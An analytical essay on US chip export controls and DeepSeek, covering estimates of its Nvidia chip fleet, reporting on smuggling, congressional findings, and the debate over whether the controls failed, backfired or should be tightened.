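The unconfirmed transcript of Liang's 2026 investor meeting gives a figure of about 20,000 H-series chips. That is in the same range as SemiAnalysis's estimate for more than a year earlier, but lower. If the transcript is accurate, either SemiAnalysis's estimate was too high or Liang was counting differently.

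At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 10,000 H800s could have completed the V3 and R1 training runs in around 12 days. Additional H100s would have helped more with experiments and serving users than with these runs.

### Evidence that DeepSeek had H100s

In June 2025 Reuters published the strongest reporting that DeepSeek had H100s. The story, which NDTV carried as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, cited three sources who said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the US ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. The sources' description fits SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, but also a few hundred.

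A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used legally acquired H800s, not H100s. Both statements could be true if Nvidia meant the chips that trained DeepSeek's models and the official meant all the chips the company could use.

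Access to H100s was not necessarily illegal. Chinese companies could rent them in data centres outside the restricted countries, unless the company was on a US trade blacklist or the seller knew the chips would help develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist, and the State Department official said it was seeking remote access in Southeast Asia. But renting probably doesn't explain most of the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis reported. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, and An and colleagues wrote that renting a cluster for around two years could cost as much as buying one.

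There was certainly a black market that could have supplied DeepSeek. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy H800s. Its industry sources said that large operations were bringing H100s into China by early 2024. CSIS also cites mid-2024 interviews by The Information with people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of more than $100 million in completed sales to China. Those sales total more than $800 million, which is less than a tenth of what Nvidia sold to China legally in the year before the H800 ban. The real total was probably higher, since journalists are unlikely to have found every network.

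Nvidia has said there is "no evidence" of its chips being diverted to China. Members of Congress argued in the 2025 *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing* that this claim was hard to reconcile with the scale of the smuggling, because data-centre equipment is large and difficult to hide.

None of this connects a particular shipment to DeepSeek. The closest public link is a February 2025 case in which Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Local media connected the case to Nvidia chips being moved from Singapore to DeepSeek, but neither the charges nor the press reports prove that DeepSeek received any. Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports a US official's 2026 allegation that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the allegation concerns a later model than R1.

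### The House Select Committee's findings

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party for the US House of Representatives, published a report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. In its summary of the findings, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", which "may have been obtained" by circumventing US export controls.

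Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* shows that the committee took this figure from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate. The committee also changed the figure's meaning. Patel and colleagues had written that DeepSeek had access to the chips, not that it had used all of them to develop its models. And the committee treated all 60,000 chips as suspect, although about 50,000 were types that Nvidia had at some point been free to sell to China.

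The committee later made stronger claims based on the same investigation. Nine days after the report, it said in its newsletter, *The Select* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other sellers. In a July letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) said its report had shown that H20s "directly enabled" R1's development. DeepSeek says it used H800s for R1's main training stages. It may have used H20s for other work on the model, but the committee's letter doesn't show whether it did.

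A later committee report says DeepSeek trained on "restricted Nvidia chips". The phrase is ambiguous because H800s have been restricted since October 2023, so it fits them even if DeepSeek bought them all legally.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee also asked Nvidia to identify customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and that it was particularly interested in Malaysia and Singapore. CSIS reports that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year, but products shipped there accounted for only 2 per cent. Nvidia said that the buyers billed in Singapore were often subsidiaries of American customers, and that it shipped their products to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China. Companies often use different addresses for billing and delivery, so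 the gap alone is not evidence of smuggling.

The committee had better evidence in January 2026, when its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. He quoted from internal documents that Nvidia had given the committee (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). According to the documents, Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". In an internal report, Nvidia also highlighted that V3's full training had taken only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours.

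The documents make DeepSeek's account of V3 more believable, since Nvidia's engineers worked with the company and also described the training chips as H800s. But their GPU-hour figure is identical to the one DeepSeek published, so Nvidia may have copied it. Moolenaar's quotations also don't show which techniques Nvidia contributed to, so it is impossible to say how much of V3's efficiency depended on Nvidia's help.

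Moolenaar argued that Nvidia had undermined the controls by helping DeepSeek get nearly frontier-level performance out of weaker chips. He didn't accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time, that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner. Nvidia's response, quoted by Mint, addressed his concerns about military use but not the technical help. The company said the Chinese military had more than enough domestic chips and no reason to depend on American technology.

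### Which chips point to a failure

High-Flyer bought the A100s before the controls existed, so they aren't evidence that the controls failed. The H20s were also legal, and their sale was a failure only if BIS should have acted sooner against chips with high memory bandwidth. Reasoning models later made such chips more valuable.

The timing suggests that late action was at least as much to blame for the H800s as the badly drafted 2022 rule, which is the usual explanation. Officials knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working, and Nvidia didn't publicly confirm the H800 until March 2023. If BIS had corrected the rule early in 2023, it would have prevented most H800 sales. It probably couldn't have stopped them all, because new rules take time to write, and there is no public record of when DeepSeek bought its chips. Still, V3 and R1 were trained on a type of chip that remained on sale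 for months after the government had recognised the problem.

Even a legally sold chip can be used illegally. A separate US rule requires a licence for goods that the seller knows are going into a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that the cluster that trained V3 probably broke this rule. That would be an enforcement failure, but whether the rule applied depends on how one measures the cluster. The House committee equates the rule's threshold of 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) with about 4,550 H20s. That implies 44 trillion operations per second per chip, which is the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion by the same measure. At that speed, it would take about 3,000 H800s to reach the threshold, and V3's cluster had 2,048. IFP's conclusion requires either a different measure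 of speed or more chips in the same facility.

The H100s are the main evidence of weak enforcement if DeepSeek had them in China. If it rented them abroad, they are instead evidence of a gap in the rules, which did not ban remote access. A foreign subsidiary could also have legally bought H100s for use outside China until October 2023, though there is no evidence that DeepSeek did this. Reuters' sources make it likely that some banned chips reached the company, but the number could be from a handful to the 10,000 reported by SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 without them.

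## The argument that the controls failed or backfired

By any estimate of its fleet, DeepSeek built R1 with far fewer chips than the largest American companies owned. Some critics of the controls conclude that they can't keep Chinese companies from reaching the frontier, because better algorithms make up for missing chips. Others go further and say the controls helped China by forcing its engineers to become efficient. Critics also argue that the controls cost American companies sales and create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. These claims often appear together, but each could be true without the others.

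### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Soon after R1's release, Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick argued that it challenged a basic assumption of US policy, that limiting China's access to advanced chips would significantly slow its AI, according to a summary in CSET's *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk?* American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership* went further, concluding that the controls had fallen short because DeepSeek trained its model without export-controlled chips. That is wrong about the H800, which BIS had controlled since October 2023. The University of Virginia researchers concluded that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated chips and got them through gaps and delays in the rules. Better algorithms let DeepSeek use fewer advanced chips, but it still needed them.

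Some critics accept that the controls have an effect. Chatham House acknowledges evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that the companies adapt, for example by managing memory better and training on text from other models. Bresnick, despite the argument about R1, later opposed loosening the controls, and in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) called the Trump administration's approach to them the most worrying part of its change in technology policy. A critic can consistently believe that controls can't stop China and still want to keep them for the delay they cause.

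How long that delay lasts depends partly on whether better algorithms work without more chips. Researchers at the University of Chicago tested this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, dividing improvements to language models into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at any scale, so a company with few chips can find and use them. Compute-dependent advances help large models but do little for small ones, or even make them worse. If most progress is compute-dependent, limiting a country's chips also limits what it can gain from better algorithms.

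The researchers compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain:

*compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method for the same performance*

A gain of 2 means the new method gets the same result with half the compute. A gain below 1 means it needs more compute than the old one.

They first used published results to estimate the gains from seven well-known techniques. One is the transformer, the basic design of modern language models. It relies on attention, a calculation that compares each token with the others. Sparse attention skips some of these comparisons, and multi-query attention stores less data for each earlier token. Rotary position embeddings encode word order, layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range, and FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. The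 seventh is mixture of experts, which DeepSeek used in V3.

The researchers then tested five of the techniques on two small versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The versions had about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each training run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the number needed to train the full-size model. They recorded the unmodified model's prediction error at the end of its run, then counted how many steps each modified model took to match it.

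| Technique | Researchers' classification | Gain estimated from published results | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Compute-dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
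| Rotary position embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Compute-independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The experiment shows that some techniques improve even very small models, which supports the critics' argument. But the largest estimated gains come from techniques that need a lot of compute. The researchers concluded that hardware controls can slow progress but can't prevent it.

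These results are hard to apply to frontier models such as V3, which has about 6,100 times as many parameters as the larger of the two models tested. The combined gain of the three compute-independent techniques fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, although by definition it should have stayed about the same. Two model sizes and unfinished training runs are too little evidence to tell whether the gain would keep shrinking.

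The published figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention and multi-query attention ended with a lower prediction error than the unmodified model, so their gains should be at least 1 under the researchers' definition, but the published gains are 0.96 and 0.93. Sparse attention also ended with a lower error than layer normalisation, so it probably helped the larger model more than the table shows. If so, the case that some techniques need scale is stronger than the researchers realised.

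The experiment also leaves out much of what DeepSeek did. The researchers didn't test mixture of experts, and their upper estimate of its gain, 11, is the ratio of Llama's GPU-hours to V3's, which has other causes too. They excluded reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that turned V3 into R1. Their measure also ignores improvements that make each step faster. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its gain on this measure is 1, meaning no improvement. DeepSeek's method of calculating and communicating at the same time would also score 1.

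Even if mixture of experts needs a lot of compute, DeepSeek had enough. The Chicago researchers say the technique works best in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. V3's pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴, based on its engineers' figure of 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. Since pre-training took about 54 days, the same 2,048 H800s could have reached 10²³ in a day and a half. Controls that leave a company with a few thousand good chips won't prevent it from using this kind of technique.

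A company with better algorithms can still fall behind competitors with more chips. CSIS cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms improve AI performance about threefold a year and growing compute another 4.6-fold, for a combined 13.8-fold. A company that had every new algorithm but could never add compute would need about 2.4 years to make the progress that others made in one. It would keep reaching levels that had recently been the frontier while falling further behind. The calculation is simplified, since Chinese companies' compute hasn't been frozen, but it shows why those companies could keep releasing good models even if the controls work.

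The calculation may also overestimate what the restricted company can achieve, because finding new algorithms takes compute too. The Chicago researchers point out that organisations with more compute can test more ideas, including ideas that would help small models.

### Did scarcity make Chinese engineers more efficient?

John Villasenor wrote in a January 2025 commentary for Brookings that "scarcity fosters innovation." On this view, the controls might be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips efficiently. The argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, which now seems likely for the final training runs. But Villasenor also wrote that China had a robust black market in chips and could often use computing power abroad. Both would reduce the scarcity that was supposed to push Chinese companies to innovate.

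Angela Zhang (2025), a law professor, also argued that the controls backfired. In a version of the essay published in The Strategist as *Will DeepSeek upend US tech dominance?*, Zhang offered an explanation for why American companies hadn't produced similar models first. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft sell chips or computing power and also own stakes in AI developers. Zhang argued that because these companies profit when developers use more computing power, they had less reason to push for cheaper models.

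Zhang's evidence fits another explanation, price competition, equally well. DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and both large companies and startups then produced cheap, capable models. Such competition would encourage efficiency even if chips were plentiful. Zhang concluded that DeepSeek's success had more to do with market competition than with rivalry between countries, which makes the controls a smaller part of the explanation.

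Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, agrees that DeepSeek concentrated on efficiency, especially on methods suited to the H800's limits, because this was the most attractive research open to it. But Allen thinks the controls can't have caused something that every leading AI company was already doing. High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed, although it cared more about speed of response in trading. For example, it built its A100 cluster from a cheaper version of the chip.

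This reply shows that the controls didn't start DeepSeek's interest in efficiency, but they could still have increased it. Allen also says that DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend and weren't a sharp acceleration. This is more relevant, because if scarcity had a large effect, DeepSeek should have been ahead of the trend.

Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, rejects the argument more firmly than Allen does. He says that DeepSeek's innovations came mainly from its talented engineers, not from the controls. He also says that DeepSeek had only slightly fewer resources than American companies, because its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major ones had. But more than half of those chips were slow H20s, so the fleet was equivalent to about half as many H100s. If the American companies had H100s, the gap would be four- to sixfold,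 which is enough to influence a company's research.

DeepSeek's papers support a position between Allen's and Amodei's. The H800's slow interconnect clearly affected some of the engineers' choices, but it made V3's mixture-of-experts design, the source of the model's largest saving, harder to use. A shortage of chips could still have made the design attractive, though American researchers with plenty of chips had worked on it too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* traces the design's use in language models to two papers by Google researchers, from 2017 and 2022.

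RAND argued in a February 2025 commentary, first published in The Wire China, that a shortage of computing power may encourage efficient methods but also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how widely they can apply what they find. If less computing power led to better innovation, small startups would lead AI instead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. Startups also lack things other than chips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. But Villasenor's claim that the controls may be accelerating China's progress holds only if the gains from scarcity outweigh the lost experiments, and the commentary offers no evidence that they did.

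Allen's second reply is that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved without the controls, when it might by then have overtaken the United States. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies were already producing more AI patents than American companies and nearly as many highly cited papers. The Diplomat (2025) suggests instead that, without the controls, Chinese companies might simply have copied their American competitors' heavy spending. The controls would have backfired only if that spending had produced worse models than DeepSeek's efficiency did. That seems unlikely, since companies that can afford more chips can still look for better algorithms.

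Allen's remaining reply is that any chips Nvidia had sold to China would have come at the expense of other customers, most of them American, because it couldn't make enough to meet demand. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said that he and Elon Musk once begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a dinner to take more of their money. On this account, the controls helped American companies even if they also made Chinese engineers more efficient. The argument works only while chips are scarce, and it applies best to production that Nvidia can still redirect. Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion when the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025).

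American companies can also use DeepSeek's discoveries, because DeepSeek published them. CSIS expects American companies to benefit more than Chinese ones, since they can apply the same methods to far more chips. A chip shortage in China could thus lead to innovations without improving China's relative position. That would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their methods, or if China gained a comparable supply of chips.

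### Lost sales and Chinese rivals

In the August 2025 commentary, Villasenor made the economic argument that the harder it was for China to buy American AI chips, the more it would invest in its own, particularly Huawei's. Huawei already sells many phones and other devices abroad, and if its AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, customers who used those devices might choose Huawei for their data centres too. Villasenor would let American companies sell China highly capable chips, but not their best ones.

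ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Steinfeld (2025) adds that the controls create obstacles in chip research and design, where American industry is strongest, and could encourage Chinese research in directions the United States can't control. The American Action Forum warns that lower revenue would leave American companies with less to spend on research. However, it was mainly criticising the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world.

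Nvidia has the most direct financial interest in this argument. According to CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, Huang reportedly told President Trump that China could bring in billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year ending in January 2025, according to CSIS's account of its filings. Huang knows the market better than most critics do, but his company would gain from weaker controls whether or not the existing ones strengthened Huawei. Nvidia's lost sales also don't measure the harm to the United States, because while chips were scarce, other customers would have bought most of what China couldn't, protecting Nvidia's research budget.

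The economist Barry Eichengreen (2025) argued that the controls are ineffective or even counterproductive if China closes the technology gap faster than it would have without them. He thought the more serious danger was that China would develop its own chips and chipmaking equipment faster, and compared China's position to France's in the 1960s. In 1964 the United States refused to export advanced computers to the French Atomic Energy Commission, which could have used them to design a hydrogen bomb. Two years later France launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build its own computer industry, with a planned investment of over 1 billion francs in the first five years.

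France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, so the controls had delayed it only briefly. Eichengreen explains that companies such as IBM obtained exemptions, that information flowed between IBM's American and French plants, and that French scientists used slightly older computers when they couldn't get the latest ones. DeepSeek's use of H800s and old A100s is obviously similar.

But Plan Calcul failed. Officials micromanaged the company at its centre, which relied on government contracts and faced little competition, and they excluded the French firm with the most expertise because it was foreign-owned. The French case is therefore good evidence that a country can get around controls, but not that controls create strong competitors. Eichengreen calls DeepSeek "one data point" against the current controls, but R1 is an AI model made on American chips. It provides almost no evidence about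 whether China's chip industry was growing faster than it would have without the controls.

China was already trying to replace American chips before the 2022 controls. According to CSIS, a government policy ordered public agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to benefit with an AI chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was due to make in 2020. The first Trump administration then used an export control to cut Huawei off from TSMC, which held Huawei back and helped Nvidia keep customers it might have lost.

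The 2020 measure restricted Huawei's ability to make chips, while a ban on Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more customers. AI Frontiers assesses the two kinds of control separately and finds that limits on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. Villasenor's argument is strongest against a ban on chip sales that leaves Huawei free to expand production.

Selling chips to China also has risks. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that critics warn American companies could end up financing the Chinese technology that makes their own products obsolete.

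### What would settle whether the controls backfired

The controls fairly clearly influenced DeepSeek's engineering. Critics make the more important claim that China ended up with better AI, or a stronger chip industry, than it would have had without the controls. Most of what they cite from R1's release is evidence that the controls affected DeepSeek's engineering, which isn't enough to establish that claim.

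The most useful evidence would compare how much compute Chinese and American companies needed to reach the same performance over several years. If scarcity caused the efficiency, Chinese companies should have started gaining efficiency faster than American ones after the controls tightened in October 2023. If both improved at the same rate, ordinary progress would be a better explanation. Leading American companies publish too little about their training for anyone to make this comparison properly. DeepSeek's record can't provide a before-and-after comparison, because the company was founded in 2023 and has never operated without the controls.

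In July 2024, Liang estimated that Chinese developers were still two to four times less efficient than the best elsewhere, which is evidence against the claim. But Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023, so by July they had had only nine months to adapt to a severe shortage.

Comparing companies within China would also help. If scarcity was the main cause, the companies with the fewest chips should have made the largest efficiency gains. Zhang's list of companies with cheap models includes giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, which doesn't fit this pattern very well. But nobody has published reliable figures for how many chips each company has, and even the size of DeepSeek's fleet is uncertain. Another test is what Chinese companies do when they can get more chips. If they lose interest in efficient methods, scarcity was probably why they used them, but if they use the same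 methods to train larger models, the controls were holding them back.

It is unclear how much of China's investment in its chip industry is a response to the controls and how much the government would have paid for anyway. Chinese buyers' choices when Nvidia is allowed to sell to them again could provide some evidence. If they return to Nvidia, the ban was sending customers to Huawei, as Villasenor argues. If the government tells them to buy Chinese chips regardless, American sales can do little to slow China's push for self-reliance.

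ICLE, an American research centre, argues that the controls' success depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, and on how good China's chip industry is by then. If AI reaches that point soon, delaying China by a few years could be decisive, even if the controls also speed up Chinese chipmaking. If it takes decades, China could have time to build an industry that no longer needs American chips, and the delay would matter much less.

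## The case for tighter controls: Amodei's essay and its critics

Dario Amodei's essay of 29 January 2025 is the best-known argument that R1 was a reason to tighten the controls. Two weeks before R1's release, he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, had called for stronger controls in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. In the essay, Amodei kept to this timetable and explained why a cheap, good Chinese model didn't change it. His explanation of R1 has proved more accurate than his forecast of how many chips powerful AI would need.

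### Three premises about AI development

Amodei starts with scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers put more computing power into training them. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train can do 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Real models follow the same pattern, with each equal step in ability costing several times as much as the one before. This is the best-measured of his premises, though it holds only if everything else stays the same.

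The second premise is that companies use efficiency gains to build better models, not to buy fewer chips. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40 per cent for $5 million, or it can still spend $10 million and reach about 46 per cent. Amodei says companies choose the better model because greater intelligence is worth so much to them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued by analogy that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable (*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025)). But that is true only if people drive more than ten times as far. Amodei's premise similarly describes how AI companies had behaved so far, and it would fail if better models stopped being worth the money.

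Amodei uses his third premise to explain R1. By January 2025, companies had spent little on the second, reward-based stage of training that produces reasoning models, and he thought that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. So for a while, any company with a strong base model could catch up. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

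Figures that DeepSeek published later in 2025 support Amodei's claim about cost. R1's additional training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 needed.

### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei considered V3 a more important achievement than R1, but he argued that its low cost was still in line with the usual trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. A model as good as the American ones developed a year earlier should therefore cost a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than those models, by a factor of about two in the computing power needed to match them, which should halve its cost again:

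*expected saving = 4 (one year of falling costs) × 2 (weaker model) = 8*

On this reasoning, it would have been unsurprising for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models. Amodei considered the factor of two generous to DeepSeek. If V3 was further behind, the expected saving would be larger and V3's low cost less impressive.

Amodei also said that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. This range is the gap between the models' training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best-known model at the time, 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. Since he thought Sonnet was still clearly better in many tests, he could have argued for a longer gap.

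The 7 to 10 months don't quite fit the sum, which assumes a full year. With the shorter period, the expected saving falls to between 4.5 and 6.3. It also depends on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Expected saving after 7 months | After 10 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 2020 paper by Amodei's team at OpenAI | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 2.8-fold | RAND's figure for better algorithms | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
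| Fourfold | Amodei's guess for 2025 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

Amodei's guess agrees with other estimates from the time. RAND says that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, and that hardware performance for the same price doubles every two years. Together these make a fourfold gain each year. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips of the same generation as the H100, so newer hardware probably contributed little to its saving, and the 2.8-fold rate may be the fairer comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a range for algorithms equivalent to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

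A later experiment found slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. (Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel.) Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. However, V3's pre-training used about 370,000 times as much computing power as the largest of these experiments, and some methods work much better at large scale. The experiment also left out anything companies kept secret.

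Whether V3 beat the trend depends on how much the American models cost, and Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $20 million, it cost 3.6 times as much as DeepSeek's $5.6 million. At $30 million the ratio would be 5.4, and at $50 million it would be 9. V3 could therefore have been slightly worse than the trend or well ahead of it. Amodei, who knew the real figure, said V3 was "on-trend at best", but nobody outside Anthropic could check this.

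Even so, his range is enough to refute the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That claim compares the cost of one training run with the total spending of companies.

### From a million chips to the H20

Amodei then predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China could take the lead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in which of these outcomes occurred.

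Amodei argued that DeepSeek's fleet didn't count against the controls because the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but $10 billion or $100 billion is hard to hide. He valued the reported 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion. The eight smuggling networks that The Information found had sold at least $800 million worth of chips, which would be about 40,000 chips at Amodei's price and fewer at black-market prices. This supports his distinction between amounts that can be hidden and amounts that are hard to hide, at least for the smuggling that journalists had uncovered.

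But companies can evade the rules without smuggling finished chips. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei. That is far more than the tens of thousands of chips that Amodei expected to leak. Reports of TSMC's production came out in October 2024, and the US government tightened its rules for chip manufacturers in January 2025.

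Legal sales could be even larger. China reportedly imported about a million reduced-performance Nvidia chips in 2024. If all of them were H20s, they would have had the computing speed of about 150,000 H100s and been more useful than that many H100s for running models. Amodei's argument would therefore make little sense if Nvidia could keep selling the H20, and he called for a ban. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said the H20 was unsuitable for training a base model like V3 but might have helped with R1's second stage, which involves a lot of inference. He wanted a broad ban that didn't cover games consoles.

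The steps of the argument rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| More training compute gives better models, other things being equal | Measured across many models |
| The cost of a given quality falls about fourfold a year | A guess, close to published estimates |
| Companies spend the savings on better models | Their behaviour up to then |
| Extremely powerful AI arrives in 2026–2027 and needs millions of chips | A forecast |
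| China can't make or smuggle millions of good chips in that time | A forecast, with some evidence about smuggling and Huawei's output |
| With equally good AI, China could take a military lead | A political judgement |
| The United States and its allies should be ahead | A value judgement |

The technical premises explain why R1 wasn't a disaster for American companies, but they don't establish that a ban on the H20 would decide who leads the world. That conclusion depends on all of the last four claims.

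### What RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation and Ball asked for

Three other responses from the same two weeks also rejected the idea that the controls had failed, but made less dramatic forecasts. Ball, writing on 28 January, thought that the controls should deny China an AI "computing ecosystem" rather than a particular model. A country gets economic and military benefits by running AI for millions of people, which takes far more chips than training one model. Governments can't put export controls on discoveries, such as R1's relatively simple training method.

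The Foundation for American Innovation made a similar argument about total computing power and also argued that January 2025 was too early to judge the controls. The rules set a fixed limit on performance while new chips keep improving, so each new generation that China can't buy widens the gap. China's existing chips will also eventually wear out. In January 2025, Nvidia was just starting to deliver its next generation, Blackwell.

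However, the foundation overstated the danger of lifting the controls. It predicted that tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips would suddenly start flowing to China, but Nvidia was already unable to meet demand and could not have supplied them that quickly.

RAND focused on how slowly the US government acted. The press reported in July 2024 that the US planned to restrict high-bandwidth memory, but the restriction came only in December, which gave Chinese companies five months to stockpile the memory. RAND warned that the H20 chip, which includes a large amount of this memory, would let China get around the new restriction.

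| Measure | Amodei | RAND | Foundation for American Innovation | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not requested |
| Restrict remote access | Eventually, at large scale | Not requested separately | Yes, by passing the Remote Access Security Act | Not requested |
| Strengthen BIS | Strict enforcement, without details | More capacity and staff who understand chips | Modern technology, chip location checks and a whistleblower programme | Not requested |
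| Update the rules faster | Yes | Yes | Not requested separately | Not requested |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Mentioned its limits on Chinese front companies | Said it addressed critical gaps | Wanted to add to it, but called it complex | Warned that it could make Chinese chips more attractive abroad |
| Measures beyond chips | Better protection against theft of models | A broader strategy, without details | American open models as a tool of diplomacy | Support for open models, and federal action to prevent conflicting state AI laws |

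The three that asked for an H20 restriction got one in April 2025, though it lasted only a few months.

Amodei and the Foundation for American Innovation disagreed most about remote access. The foundation considered it a major gap, because a Chinese company could use banned chips without importing them. It cited Singapore's 22 per cent share of Nvidia's projected revenue, but this is weak evidence, because companies billed in Singapore often had their chips delivered elsewhere. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to close the gap in 2024, but the Senate had not acted. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was less worried about rented chips, since the United States could cut off access at once, while a company that owned chips could train one model after another. He acknowledged that cutting off access would not take back a model that a company had already trained.

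Unlike the others, Ball defended the existing controls without asking for new ones, and most of his proposals concerned American AI policy. His argument also relies on the fewest assumptions, since it doesn't depend on when extremely powerful AI arrives or how many chips it takes. Its drawback is that no single Chinese model could count as evidence against it. Testing it would require measuring how much AI Chinese companies can run, not how well their best model does on benchmarks.

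### Commercial interests and political values

Amodei was arguing for a policy that would hold back DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic. Chip controls may also lower Anthropic's costs. The Foundation for American Innovation expected chip prices to rise for American companies if Chinese buyers could bid freely. American companies' interests differ, though. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported in March 2025 that Anthropic's support for stronger controls put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia.

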